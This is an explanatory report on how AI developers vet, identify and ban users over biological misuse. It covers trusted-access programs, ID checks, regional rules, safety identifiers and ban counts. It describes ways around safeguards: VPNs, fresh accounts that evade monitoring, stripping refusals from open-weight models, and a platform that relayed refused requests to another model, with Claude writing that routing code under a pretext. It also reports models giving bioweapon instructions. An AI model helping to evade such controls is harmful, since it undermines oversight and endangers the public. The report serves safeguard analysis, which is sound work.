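In October 2026, the UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times reports that it is part of a £165 million national initiative. The St Kitts Nevis Observer published the terms in what seems to be the government's own text.

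The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense program. Anthropic promises up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind's scientists will work with the lab on research. The company says it "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialized science models, while the other two companies have committed to providing access.

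An organization that applies by form must already exist, with staff, policies and someone who can sign for them. These companies promised access to a lab that the government was still setting up, so they could not have examined its controls on users. The government had not yet described the lab's scientific advisory committee either. The companies presumably trusted the government, and may plan to check the lab later.

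That trust is reasonable as far as impostors are concerned, because the UK government's identity is not in doubt. A government can also investigate people using security clearances and intelligence records, which a company can't. But the lab will be independent of the government, so its staff may not go through such checks. It also plans to work with universities, companies and public bodies in the UK and abroad. Unless the agreements limit access to the lab's own employees, a researcher at a partner university could use a model whose developer had never vetted her.

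The developer also gives up some freedom to refuse or withdraw access. If OpenAI suspends a small company's access, it loses one customer, but cutting off a lab that ministers have announced would mean a public dispute with a government that may also regulate AI. Part of the lab's job is to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, in which its corporate backers have a business interest. A company would therefore have reasons to hesitate over a doubtful case, though this doesn't mean it would ignore clear evidence of misuse.

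The public learns the customer's name and the value of the contribution from such an agreement, but not from an application form. The public doesn't learn which safeguards the companies will lift, for how many people, or who will review their use. Access through Rosalind Biodefense comes with a published exclusion of dangerous gain-of-function research, but the government's description of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's access includes no comparable limit.

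In a similar arrangement in the United States, Google DeepMind gives AI science tools to all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories through an early access program (Google Cloud, 2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory published plans to add AlphaGenome, a model that helps scientists interpret the non-coding part of DNA, in early 2026. Admitting all 17 suggests that Google relied more on their membership in a government network than on a review of each laboratory, though it may have used both.

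Vetting may also work differently for a specialized model like this. A program that predicts what a stretch of DNA does may have no trained refusals to remove, so the main safeguard would be choosing who can use it.

### xAI and Meta

xAI, which makes the Grok models, identified expert-level biology as its area of highest concern in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The safeguard it describes in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests that lower the barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones. With its mitigations in place, xAI judged that Grok 4 Fast posed a low risk of malicious use. It assessed CBRN capabilities again in April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), under its own safety framework.

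These refusals depend on the request rather than the user's credentials, so xAI can make the low-risk claim without vetting anyone. That would be consistent with xAI offering no exemptions, and The Irish Times doesn't name xAI among the companies with trusted access programs. But a newspaper's list is weak evidence that xAI has no program, and xAI could have private arrangements with particular customers.

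The lack of a vetted access program is reassuring only if a company's ordinary safeguards are strict, because a company whose model seldom refuses biologists has little reason to exempt them. Attackers can also choose the company that suits them. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research from July, which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and tools from the Chinese company DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices.

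Meta isn't on the newspaper's list either, but its absence doesn't show whether Meta exempts anyone from biology safeguards, who would decide, or whether such access would count toward a claim that its models are safe. These questions hardly apply to the Llama models, whose weights Meta has released to the public, because Meta can't control who uses a downloaded copy.

### Models that anyone can download

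Google also releases open-weight models, in its Gemma family. None of the controls in this reference works on such a model once someone has downloaded it. The model runs on the user's own computer, so there is no account to verify or ban. Requests never reach the developer's servers, so the developer cannot block them with a classifier or review them later. Only the refusals trained into the model remain, and Guerra's team at RAND found in 2026 that these are cheap to remove. The team also found that the models it tested had capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra concluded that many capable actors could get a highly capable model without its refusals.

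Vetting users of a hosted model can therefore prevent only the risk that model adds beyond the best open-weight one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of success using the internet alone, 5% using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and 6% using a restricted hosted model. Perfect vetting would lower his chance from 6% to 5%, not to 2%. If the next hosted model raised his chance to 12% while open-weight models stayed at 5%, the same vetting would lower it by seven percentage points.

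The size of the real difference is disputed. Anthropic's August judgment that Fable 5 offers capabilities available nowhere else seems to conflict with RAND's finding of "quite comparable" unless they compared different models or tasks. They probably did, since RAND tested only a few open-weight models and Anthropic was describing its newest model. Vetting is also still somewhat useful against people who lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves, though someone else could remove the safeguards once and share the result.

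Open-weight models also affect what counts as sufficient. When Google DeepMind estimates the remaining risk of a release, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less protected, because its own release would then add less danger. The clearest example is an open-weight model without working safeguards. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its mitigations would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection."

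Some checks on customers apply whichever model an attacker used. Guerra's team recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, alongside managed access to models, early detection of misuse and the ability to trace an attack. According to the Hindustan Times, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed a letter asking the US government to require this screening. Companies that sell DNA would have to check each sequence and verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping. Congress had not passed such a law when the newspaper reported on the letter.

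## How do developers identify ordinary customers, and what does the check stop?

Most people who use a hosted model never apply for vetted access. They get the public version with its classifiers switched on, so the developer has less need to know who they are. How much it knows depends mostly on how they reach the model.

When a consumer signs up for ChatGPT or Claude, the developer gets an email address or a login from another service, and a payment card if the customer subscribes. It may also get a phone number, which OpenAI confirms by text message or, in 12 countries, through WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* A business that uses the API gives the developer a company name and billing details, but the people typing the questions may be the business's own customers.

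When someone uses the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, or inside another company's app, the provider or the app's maker has their details. The developer learns only what that company passes on.

### When developers ask for identification

OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models through the API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under its current rules, in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may require verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programs, but it doesn't list them all.

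A business must give OpenAI its legal name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and official documents. It must also describe its activities or its intended use of the models. OpenAI may check the answers against official records and screen the business for compliance or other risks. An individual photographs an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify several. That limit probably improves safety more than the ID itself, because it makes it harder for one person to collect verified accounts.

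Customers who fail the check miss out only on the access it would have unlocked. OpenAI lets people it hasn't approved keep the access they already had. It doesn't explain individual decisions, and its staff can't override them. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes completing the ID and selfie steps, seeing a success message, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. As a result, the developer couldn't use GPT-5 through the API. This single, unconfirmed report suggests that such a check can also exclude honest people.

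For ordinary consumers, OpenAI says only that it "occasionally" needs more information, such as a government ID, to confirm that someone is eligible, and that it makes no exceptions (OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*).

Anthropic pays an outside company, Persona Identities, to run its identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks," or for other safety and compliance reasons. Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organization also needs its legal name, address and registration number. Passing can be a step toward joining one of the special programs that customers apply for through Anthropic's Verification Portal.

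An identity check doesn't loosen the biology safeguards at either company. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains why ChatGPT may delay or withhold an answer. OpenAI suggests narrowing the request, or contacting support if ChatGPT repeatedly blocks clearly harmless work, but doesn't offer identity verification as a way past the block.

### Restrictions by country and ownership

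Both companies also restrict customers by location. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and may block or suspend accounts that use the API, or offer it to others, anywhere else. The list includes Afghanistan and is a poor guide to biological risk.

Anthropic goes further and looks at who owns a customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The rule also covers customers who get access through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A Singapore laboratory wholly owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff lived in Singapore.

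Developers need to enforce location and ownership restrictions differently. A developer can estimate a user's location from the network address, but a virtual private network (VPN) makes the user appear to be somewhere else, and people in China still reach the blocked services. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons the company might ban someone after verification. An ID doesn't establish where a user is, since a passport shows citizenship rather than current location.

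To enforce the ownership rule, Anthropic has to know who owns the customer, and a name, address and registration number don't show that. Indirect ownership is even harder to assess. For example, a company in a barred country might own 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a laboratory abroad. The company would control the laboratory through the holding company, but multiplying the shares gives it only a 36% stake. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would count such a stake, though its broader wording about control would presumably cover it.

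Anthropic adopted the rule because authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and because rivals could use Claude's answers to train their own models. As a biology safeguard, the rule is weak against front companies and recruited employees, as are the country limits on Mythos, and it does not stop a malicious individual who lives in a permitted country.

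### What the checks establish

| Check | What it shows when it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number or payment card | The user had the use of that phone or card | The user's name, and whether they have other accounts |
| Government ID and selfie | A real person with that name took part in the check | Who uses the account afterward, and for what |
| Business verification | A registered organization exists, and its representative had authority to apply | What its staff and customers ask the model |
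| Country and ownership rules | The user or company appears to belong to a permitted place | Whether a VPN or an undisclosed owner hides the truth |

None of these checks shows that a customer is competent or honest. Both companies refuse student cards and employee badges as ID, reasonably, because these are easier to forge and harder to verify. But these are also the documents that would hint at whether someone works in biology. OpenAI asks businesses about their intended use, but the answer is only as reliable as the person who gives it.

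An anonymous amateur seeking help with a weapon will probably not have to show ID at first, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires it of everyone. The classifiers are his first obstacle. His identity becomes important if he keeps trying, because of how OpenAI looks for misuse. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of help from a model. It therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged malicious use rather than trying to block every dangerous question, according to *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

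A monitor can detect such a pattern only if the requests can be linked to the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags an account after ten suspicious questions and the amateur needs answers to 60. If he used one account, it would be flagged after a sixth of his questions. If he could keep opening accounts under new names, he might never reach ten on any of them. A limit of one account per ID would make this much harder, but only if OpenAI asked him to verify his identity. Developers can also link accounts in other ways, such as through a shared payment card.

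The same problem affects a newer safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A flagged amateur who opened a second account that OpenAI couldn't link to the first would presumably get the model's ordinary, less cautious responses again.

A thief with a stolen login or API key benefits from whatever check the owner passed. The developer's records then identify the wrong person, though they give the developer someone to contact. Asking for a new selfie when an account's behavior changes could expose a thief on a consumer account, but it wouldn't work for an API key, which software uses. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to revoke a key promptly if they believe someone has exposed or misused it, but this depends on the customer noticing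 the problem.

A genuine scientist with bad intent can pass every check without lying. Her passport is real, her institute is on the register and her country is on the list. Having her name on record might deter her and would help investigators afterward. The classifiers still apply to her ordinary account, so she is a much more serious problem for trusted access programs that remove them.

### When another company stands in between

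The hardest case for a developer is a reseller with many users behind one account. Suppose a study app with 10,000 users sends all their questions to OpenAI through one API account. OpenAI deals with the app's operator, and only the operator deals with the users directly. If a user asks about enhancing a virus, OpenAI's classifier can block the answer, but OpenAI can't tell from the account alone whether the next worrying question comes from the same person.

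OpenAI's partial solution is the safety identifier, a code that the business attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells businesses to make the code by hashing an email address or internal ID, which turns it into a scrambled string, so that OpenAI receives no personal information. OpenAI can block an identifier from its models when it is confident that the user has violated its policies. It currently lists risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity as grounds for restricting an identifier.

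If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organization's access to GPT-5, the model it introduced these checks for. An honest reseller can use the warning to find the user responsible.

Identifiers are optional, but developers have an incentive to adopt them because OpenAI can then block one user without affecting the rest. OpenAI states this most clearly for cybersecurity, where an organization that doesn't use them may temporarily lose access for all its users. If that happened to the study app, 9,999 other people would lose access along with the user OpenAI meant to block.

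OpenAI has to trust the identifier because the business creates it. A blocked user who opens a new account in the app will probably get a new identifier, and OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this. OpenAI will not recognize a user who moves to a different app unless both apps hash the same email address in the same way. A dishonest reseller could pass every business check and still give its users new identifiers each day.

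The business also largely decides how carefully to identify its users. OpenAI advises that users should generally have to register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. For people trying a product without logging in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, which identifies a visit and may change the next time the person returns. The identity check is therefore weak if any company in the chain is careless.

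Cloud providers create a similar gap. A drug company that uses Claude through Google's cloud service has its account with Google, and Anthropic may not see what the company asks. To join the Cyber Verification Program through Google Cloud Agent Platform, a customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't receive that data by default.

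Anthropic fixes this for cyber customers by making them link their cloud accounts to an Anthropic account. An Amazon customer creates an Anthropic account, signs in to the Verification Portal and enters its 12-digit Amazon account number. It then uses a link or command from Anthropic to create a role inside the Amazon account, and Anthropic checks that the role is there. Only someone with administrative control could create the role, so its presence is evidence that the customer controls the account. Google customers run a command on their project, and Microsoft customers deploy a Claude model before running commands.

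Anthropic can connect an organization it has verified to a particular cloud account and loosen safeguards only for that account. For apps made by other companies, the user requests an enrollment link from the app, signs in to Anthropic and confirms the connection. Anthropic can then vet the user directly instead of relying on the app.

Linking shows who controlled the cloud account when they set up the link, so it doesn't stop an insider or a later intruder. It also covers only customers who want extra access. An ordinary biologist on a cloud service has no reason to link her account, so her requests can stay attached to an account number that Anthropic can't match to a person.

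Anthropic will now also consider cyber customers that offer defensive products to their own clients, provided the products' users can't direct the model or see its raw output and the customer keeps data retention on. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves.

### Whether sufficiency claims rely on these checks

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report relied mainly on classifiers for the public version of Claude Opus 4 and contained no argument that Anthropic knew who its ordinary users were.

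OpenAI's 2025 post on biology has headings on training models to handle dual-use requests, detection and enforcement, testing by experts, and security, but none on identifying customers (OpenAI). Its system cards for GPT-Rosalind rely on identity and business checks, but only for organizations seeking special access. Among the public model's safeguards in the GPT-6 Astra card, the measure for flagged users comes closest to relying on identity, because it works only while OpenAI recognizes the user.

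Identity checks on ordinary customers seem to support the sufficiency claims indirectly, by making bans and monitoring harder to escape. How much a failed check matters depends on which claim the developer is making. If the classifiers reliably block dangerous answers, someone who opens five accounts will be refused on all of them. If the developer claims that it will catch misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable, the extra accounts weaken that claim directly. OpenAI's framework addresses this by suggesting a test of whether people can create accounts that escape detection. Outsiders would learn more from the result of that test than from a description of which documents the company accepts.

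### The privacy objection

Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that users objected when Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it might ask for ID. The data collected includes facial geometry templates, which are face measurements that software uses to match a selfie to an ID. Unlike a leaked password, a face can't be replaced. People also ask chatbots about their health and employers, so linking a passport to an account could reveal a lot about them.

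The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes reasons to doubt Persona in particular. Discord, a chat platform, chose the company for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. Separately, about 2,500 accessible files of Persona data turned up on a system authorized for US government use, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were.

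Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum data it needs, doesn't train its models on the data, and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechCrunch that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal.

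The spokesperson's argument is a good one for flagged users, who might otherwise be banned. However, according to its help page, Anthropic may also require checks for certain capabilities and as routine practice, so they could affect more users. Anthropic's promises about how it uses the data don't remove the risk of a breach at Persona or a government demand for records. OpenAI's hashed identifiers avoid much of this risk for people using other companies' apps, but they leave OpenAI unable to tell who those people are.

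Anthropic's revised privacy policy applies to consumers but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Consumers can refuse to verify their identity, though the consequences are unclear. Any ID check therefore applies to consumers with Anthropic accounts, while someone using Claude through another company's app may never have to identify themselves to Anthropic.

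## How often do developers ban accounts for biological misuse, and what do the counts show?

Knowing who a customer is matters most when a developer wants to ban them and keep them from coming back. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly explain how they decide to ban accounts, but they publish little about how often biology is the reason. Every six months, Anthropic publishes a total of all its bans. Its threat report from September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also describes five cases of worrying biological research. The closest thing to a biology figure for OpenAI comes from a newspaper investigation.

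### From a flagged request to a ban

Software does the first screening. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of violation. When one flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in narrow cases, stop it. OpenAI may also hold back an answer to an API user while it runs more checks.

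These steps deal with single answers, but Anthropic investigates patterns of violations when deciding what to do about an account. Its threat intelligence staff also look for misuse that the classifiers missed, for example by comparing an account's activity with typical usage or by following hacker forums. For some risks, Anthropic summarizes conversations and reads the summaries together, which can reveal a project whose individual requests look innocent. In 2025 Anthropic described using this method for cyber misuse and for models that operate a computer, though it would also suit biology well.

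People then review what the software has flagged. OpenAI says it uses both automated systems and human reviewers to detect biological misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which is mainly about violence, says reviewers can dismiss a flag as low-risk, send it for more detailed review, or find that the user broke the rules. OpenAI uses people at this stage because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance.

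According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its Usage Policy. But Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as alternatives, so a user may not get a warning before losing access. OpenAI usually gives API organizations seven days' warning.

Anthropic's grounds for a ban are repeated violations of its Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaching its terms of service. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it finds a bannable offense, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal at both companies. However, OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a safety identifier, so it can't reverse a mistaken block on an individual user of another company's app.

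In biology cases, OpenAI may investigate the user further and, "in egregious cases," notify law enforcement. It doesn't define "egregious," and the word "may" leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, which also leaves the decision to the company.

### The "violation rate thresholds"

Anthropic's closest statement to a rule for when it acts against an organization is on a help page for its AI for Science program, which gives researchers up to $20,000 in free API credits. The program focuses on biology and the life sciences, and Anthropic screens the proposed research for biosecurity. Anthropic says it will act "whenever an organization's prompt activity hits our violation rate thresholds." It gives the same answer to jailbreak researchers who worry that their tests will get them into trouble.

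The company doesn't specify the thresholds or say whether biology has its own. It also doesn't explain whether a violation is any request a classifier flags or only one a person has confirmed.

The word "rate" suggests a share of an organization's requests. If so, a large biology customer could have many flagged requests and still stay below the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 1%. If the classifiers flagged 20 of a university laboratory's 500 monthly requests, the rate would be 4% and Anthropic would act. If they flagged 200 of a drug company's million monthly requests, the rate would be 0.02% and Anthropic would do nothing, despite ten times as many flagged requests. A thief using the drug company's API key could ask for months of help without noticeably changing the rate.

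Anthropic may well have stricter rules for anything that looks like weapons work, and its classifiers can block a request regardless of the account's rate. But if it applies a simple percentage, account enforcement will be weakest for its largest customers, perhaps including the life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions.

Anthropic could keep the exact threshold secret and still say whether it uses a share or a count.

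### What Anthropic's totals count

Anthropic publishes its ban figures on a transparency page that it updates twice a year. Anthropic (2025) reported the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2025) reported the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026), the January edition, reported the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026), the July edition, reported the latest figure. The number of appeals for the second half of 2025 comes secondhand from a blog post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

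| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

These totals cover every kind of violation, from spam to weapons, and Anthropic doesn't report biology separately. The total for the first half of 2026 would round to 11.4 million whether Anthropic had banned 50 people for biological misuse or 5,000.

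Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no reason on the page. Fake accounts probably explain much of the rise. In its September report, Anthropic describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, partly so that rival AI companies can copy Claude's abilities. Growth in customers and better detection could also have contributed.

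The totals may not be comparable over time either. In 2025, Anthropic's introduction to the figure referred to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also named the company's terms of service and Supported Region Policy. Anthropic may have only clarified the wording, or it may have started counting more kinds of ban.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals (about 4%) in late 2024, and 42,000 after 398,000 appeals (about 11%) in the first half of 2026. The number of reversals is a minimum for the number of mistakes, because many people who lose an account never appeal. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any of the 42,000 reversed bans affected biologists.

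Anthropic counts referrals in one area, child sexual abuse material. It made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026, and it breaks the figure down partly by how it found the material. US law requires companies to report this material when they discover it, so Anthropic has to keep these records. The page gives no matching figure for referrals about biology.

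Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is another source of data. It covers content moderation and enforcement from May to December 2025, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. It leaves out most of the ways a professional biologist would use the model, such as through the API.

### Threat reports count cases

Threat reports give much more detail about far fewer accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a banned account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement and a cluster of accounts behind a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men, according to Claims Journal (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI bans Chinese, North Korean hacker accounts using ChatGPT to launch surveillance* covers an earlier OpenAI report that also describes individual cases. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker in 2026 on rivals who train their own models on answers from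 Google's models.

Companies choose which cases to put in these reports, so the number of cases doesn't show how common a type of misuse is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It also says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that someone might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

The number of cases can also differ from the number of people or accounts involved. One Iranian operator in Anthropic's September report used accounts across 16 organizations, so banning one person could add 16 to the total. Conversely, one account in the biology section belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers.

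### The hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on July 25, 2026 found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some got step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of these users to the authorities.

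Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* reports that outside experts who read some of the conversations found some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with only high school biology. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions.

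This figure separates biology from other misuse but combines it with poisons, and it counts people who asked, whatever their intent. Some were presumably curious or testing the model. Still, in the worst conversations the story describes, the user already had the answer when OpenAI closed the account, so the ban could only prevent further questions.

The Decoder also relays that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. This concern is reasonable, but the less a model refuses, the more a developer depends on finding dangerous users afterward.

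OpenAI broke no US law by not reporting anyone, and its policy says only that it may notify the police in egregious cases. If the accounts of the investigation are right, OpenAI either judged that none of these hundreds of users met that standard or didn't refer those who did. One argument for restraint is that a referral can bring armed police to the home of someone who asked a tasteless question. But a ban alone leaves a determined attacker free to try another company's model without anyone else knowing to look for him.

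The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological threats, within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It's unclear from that description whether one banned user would count as an incident.

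### The five biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's biology cases, which come from a report on activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, differ greatly from those of the ChatGPT users. They involve working scientists, some with state support, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. It withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries, and most technical details. Nobody in these cases used Fable or Mythos.

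In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function work on the chikungunya virus, which can cause weeks or months of severe pain. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but a military institute was to host the work. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. The platform got around the regional restrictions by routing its traffic through the United States. It used a service with zero data retention, and its developers got other accounts from unofficial resellers. It could also send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

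Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was running development from consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its users could still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code that sent refused requests elsewhere, because the operator presented the work as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya team's later research documents.

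Also in May, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the US had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution, connected through a US server, and used an email address that revealed little. All of the work happened on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards, because Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. It doesn't explain how it found the account.

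The third account belonged to the reseller with more than a dozen customers, and its logins shared infrastructure with a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. In about an hour, one customer used Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus, but Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

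The last two cases involved computational work on venoms and toxins, described largely as a search for new drugs. In one, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. The classifiers let most of this work through too, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons. In May, the company banned the accounts in both cases for evading its regional restrictions.

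These bans show that ban counts can also miss biology cases. If Anthropic published a table of bans by policy, these two might well appear under regional restrictions, and the biology row could be zero. The regional rule let Anthropic ban the accounts without judging the scientists' intentions. If the scientists had lived in a permitted country and written the same prompts, Anthropic would have needed another reason to ban them, and the classifiers had not provided one.

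Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential, but Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* presents all of them as potentially concerning.

Other coverage also overstated the findings. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the first case better than the last three, in which Claude did much of what the scientists asked. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* says the cases themselves provide "evidence of capability," but Anthropic had written that about laboratory-style tests of its models.

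The scientists can't easily reply without identifying themselves, and outside biologists can't check Anthropic's reading of projects they can't identify. CBS News quotes only Anthropic. Anonymity protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but it leaves the public with only Anthropic's account. Anthropic told The New York Times that vaccine research can look much like weapons research and that it had erred on the side of caution, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. If so, some of the people it banned may have been doing legitimate work.

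Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard, and that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities. The toxin cases support the first conclusion well, but the second is harder to establish from them because the people involved had much of what a vetting process requires, such as employment, funding and a plausible research purpose. Reviewers would have to find problems that these credentials don't reveal, including an undisclosed military partner.

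### How much misuse do the bans miss?

The September cases show that Anthropic's detection sometimes works, but not how often it fails, because Anthropic doesn't know about the accounts it never noticed. The chikungunya case suggests there could be many, since one blocked request led Anthropic to a platform already serving dozens of researchers. All five cases involve professional scientists, and the 30-day search started from known institutions, so it wouldn't have found a lone amateur.

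The number of accounts a developer bans for biological misuse does not show how many misusers it missed. In a hypothetical case, a developer correctly bans 20 accounts. If it caught 80% of misusers, it missed five out of 25, but if it caught only 20%, it missed 80 out of 100.

A change in the count is just as ambiguous. If the developer's bans rise from 20 to 40 in the next six months, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at detecting it. A fall from 20 to zero could mean that the safeguards deterred everyone, or that misusers moved to accounts with zero data retention.

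A claim that monitoring is a sufficient safeguard therefore depends on the detection rate. It also depends on response time, because the influenza researcher had weeks of help before Anthropic acted. OpenAI's framework suggests measuring detection accuracy and response times.

### How many innocent people get flagged?

Aiming for a very high detection rate causes a different problem. Real misusers are so rare that most flagged accounts can be false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has a million accounts and 10 belong to people seeking biological weapons. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag nine of those 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the other accounts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers.

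If the developer banned everyone on the list, it could report more than 1,000 bans for biological misuse, but about 99% of them would be mistakes. So human review comes before a ban, and a ban count means little unless the developer also explains how it confirmed each violation.

Even if reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent users and kept eight of the nine misusers on the list, the developer would ban about 58 accounts, and only about one in seven would belong to a misuser. To do better, reviewers would need other evidence, such as a link to an account the developer had already banned or a false statement about where the user works.

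The false alarms would also fall mostly on biologists. If 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to biologists and all 1,000 false alarms came from them, the detector would flag 5% of those biologists, possibly including the postdoc who asked about viral surface proteins.

Because misuse could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it blocked legitimate biology questions on Fable 5. But a mistaken ban cuts the postdoc off from the whole service, and a mistaken referral could bring the police to her laboratory, so a developer needs much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag before taking either step.

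## Who outside the developers can check these controls today?

An outsider would need to see case files to find out whether a developer's reviewers have such evidence before they ban someone. Developers don't publish these files or their files on vetting and exemptions. Several groups of outsiders see some of the relevant information, and since October 2026 a few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic.

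### The public and the applicants

Anyone can read the developers' forms, help pages, system cards and threat reports. A careful reader can learn what a developer has promised, and sometimes notice that it has weakened a promise or skipped a step in its argument, but can learn little about whether staff keep the promises. For example, OpenAI's application form requires an institution to name someone responsible for insider threats, but a reader can't tell from the form whether OpenAI ever calls that person.

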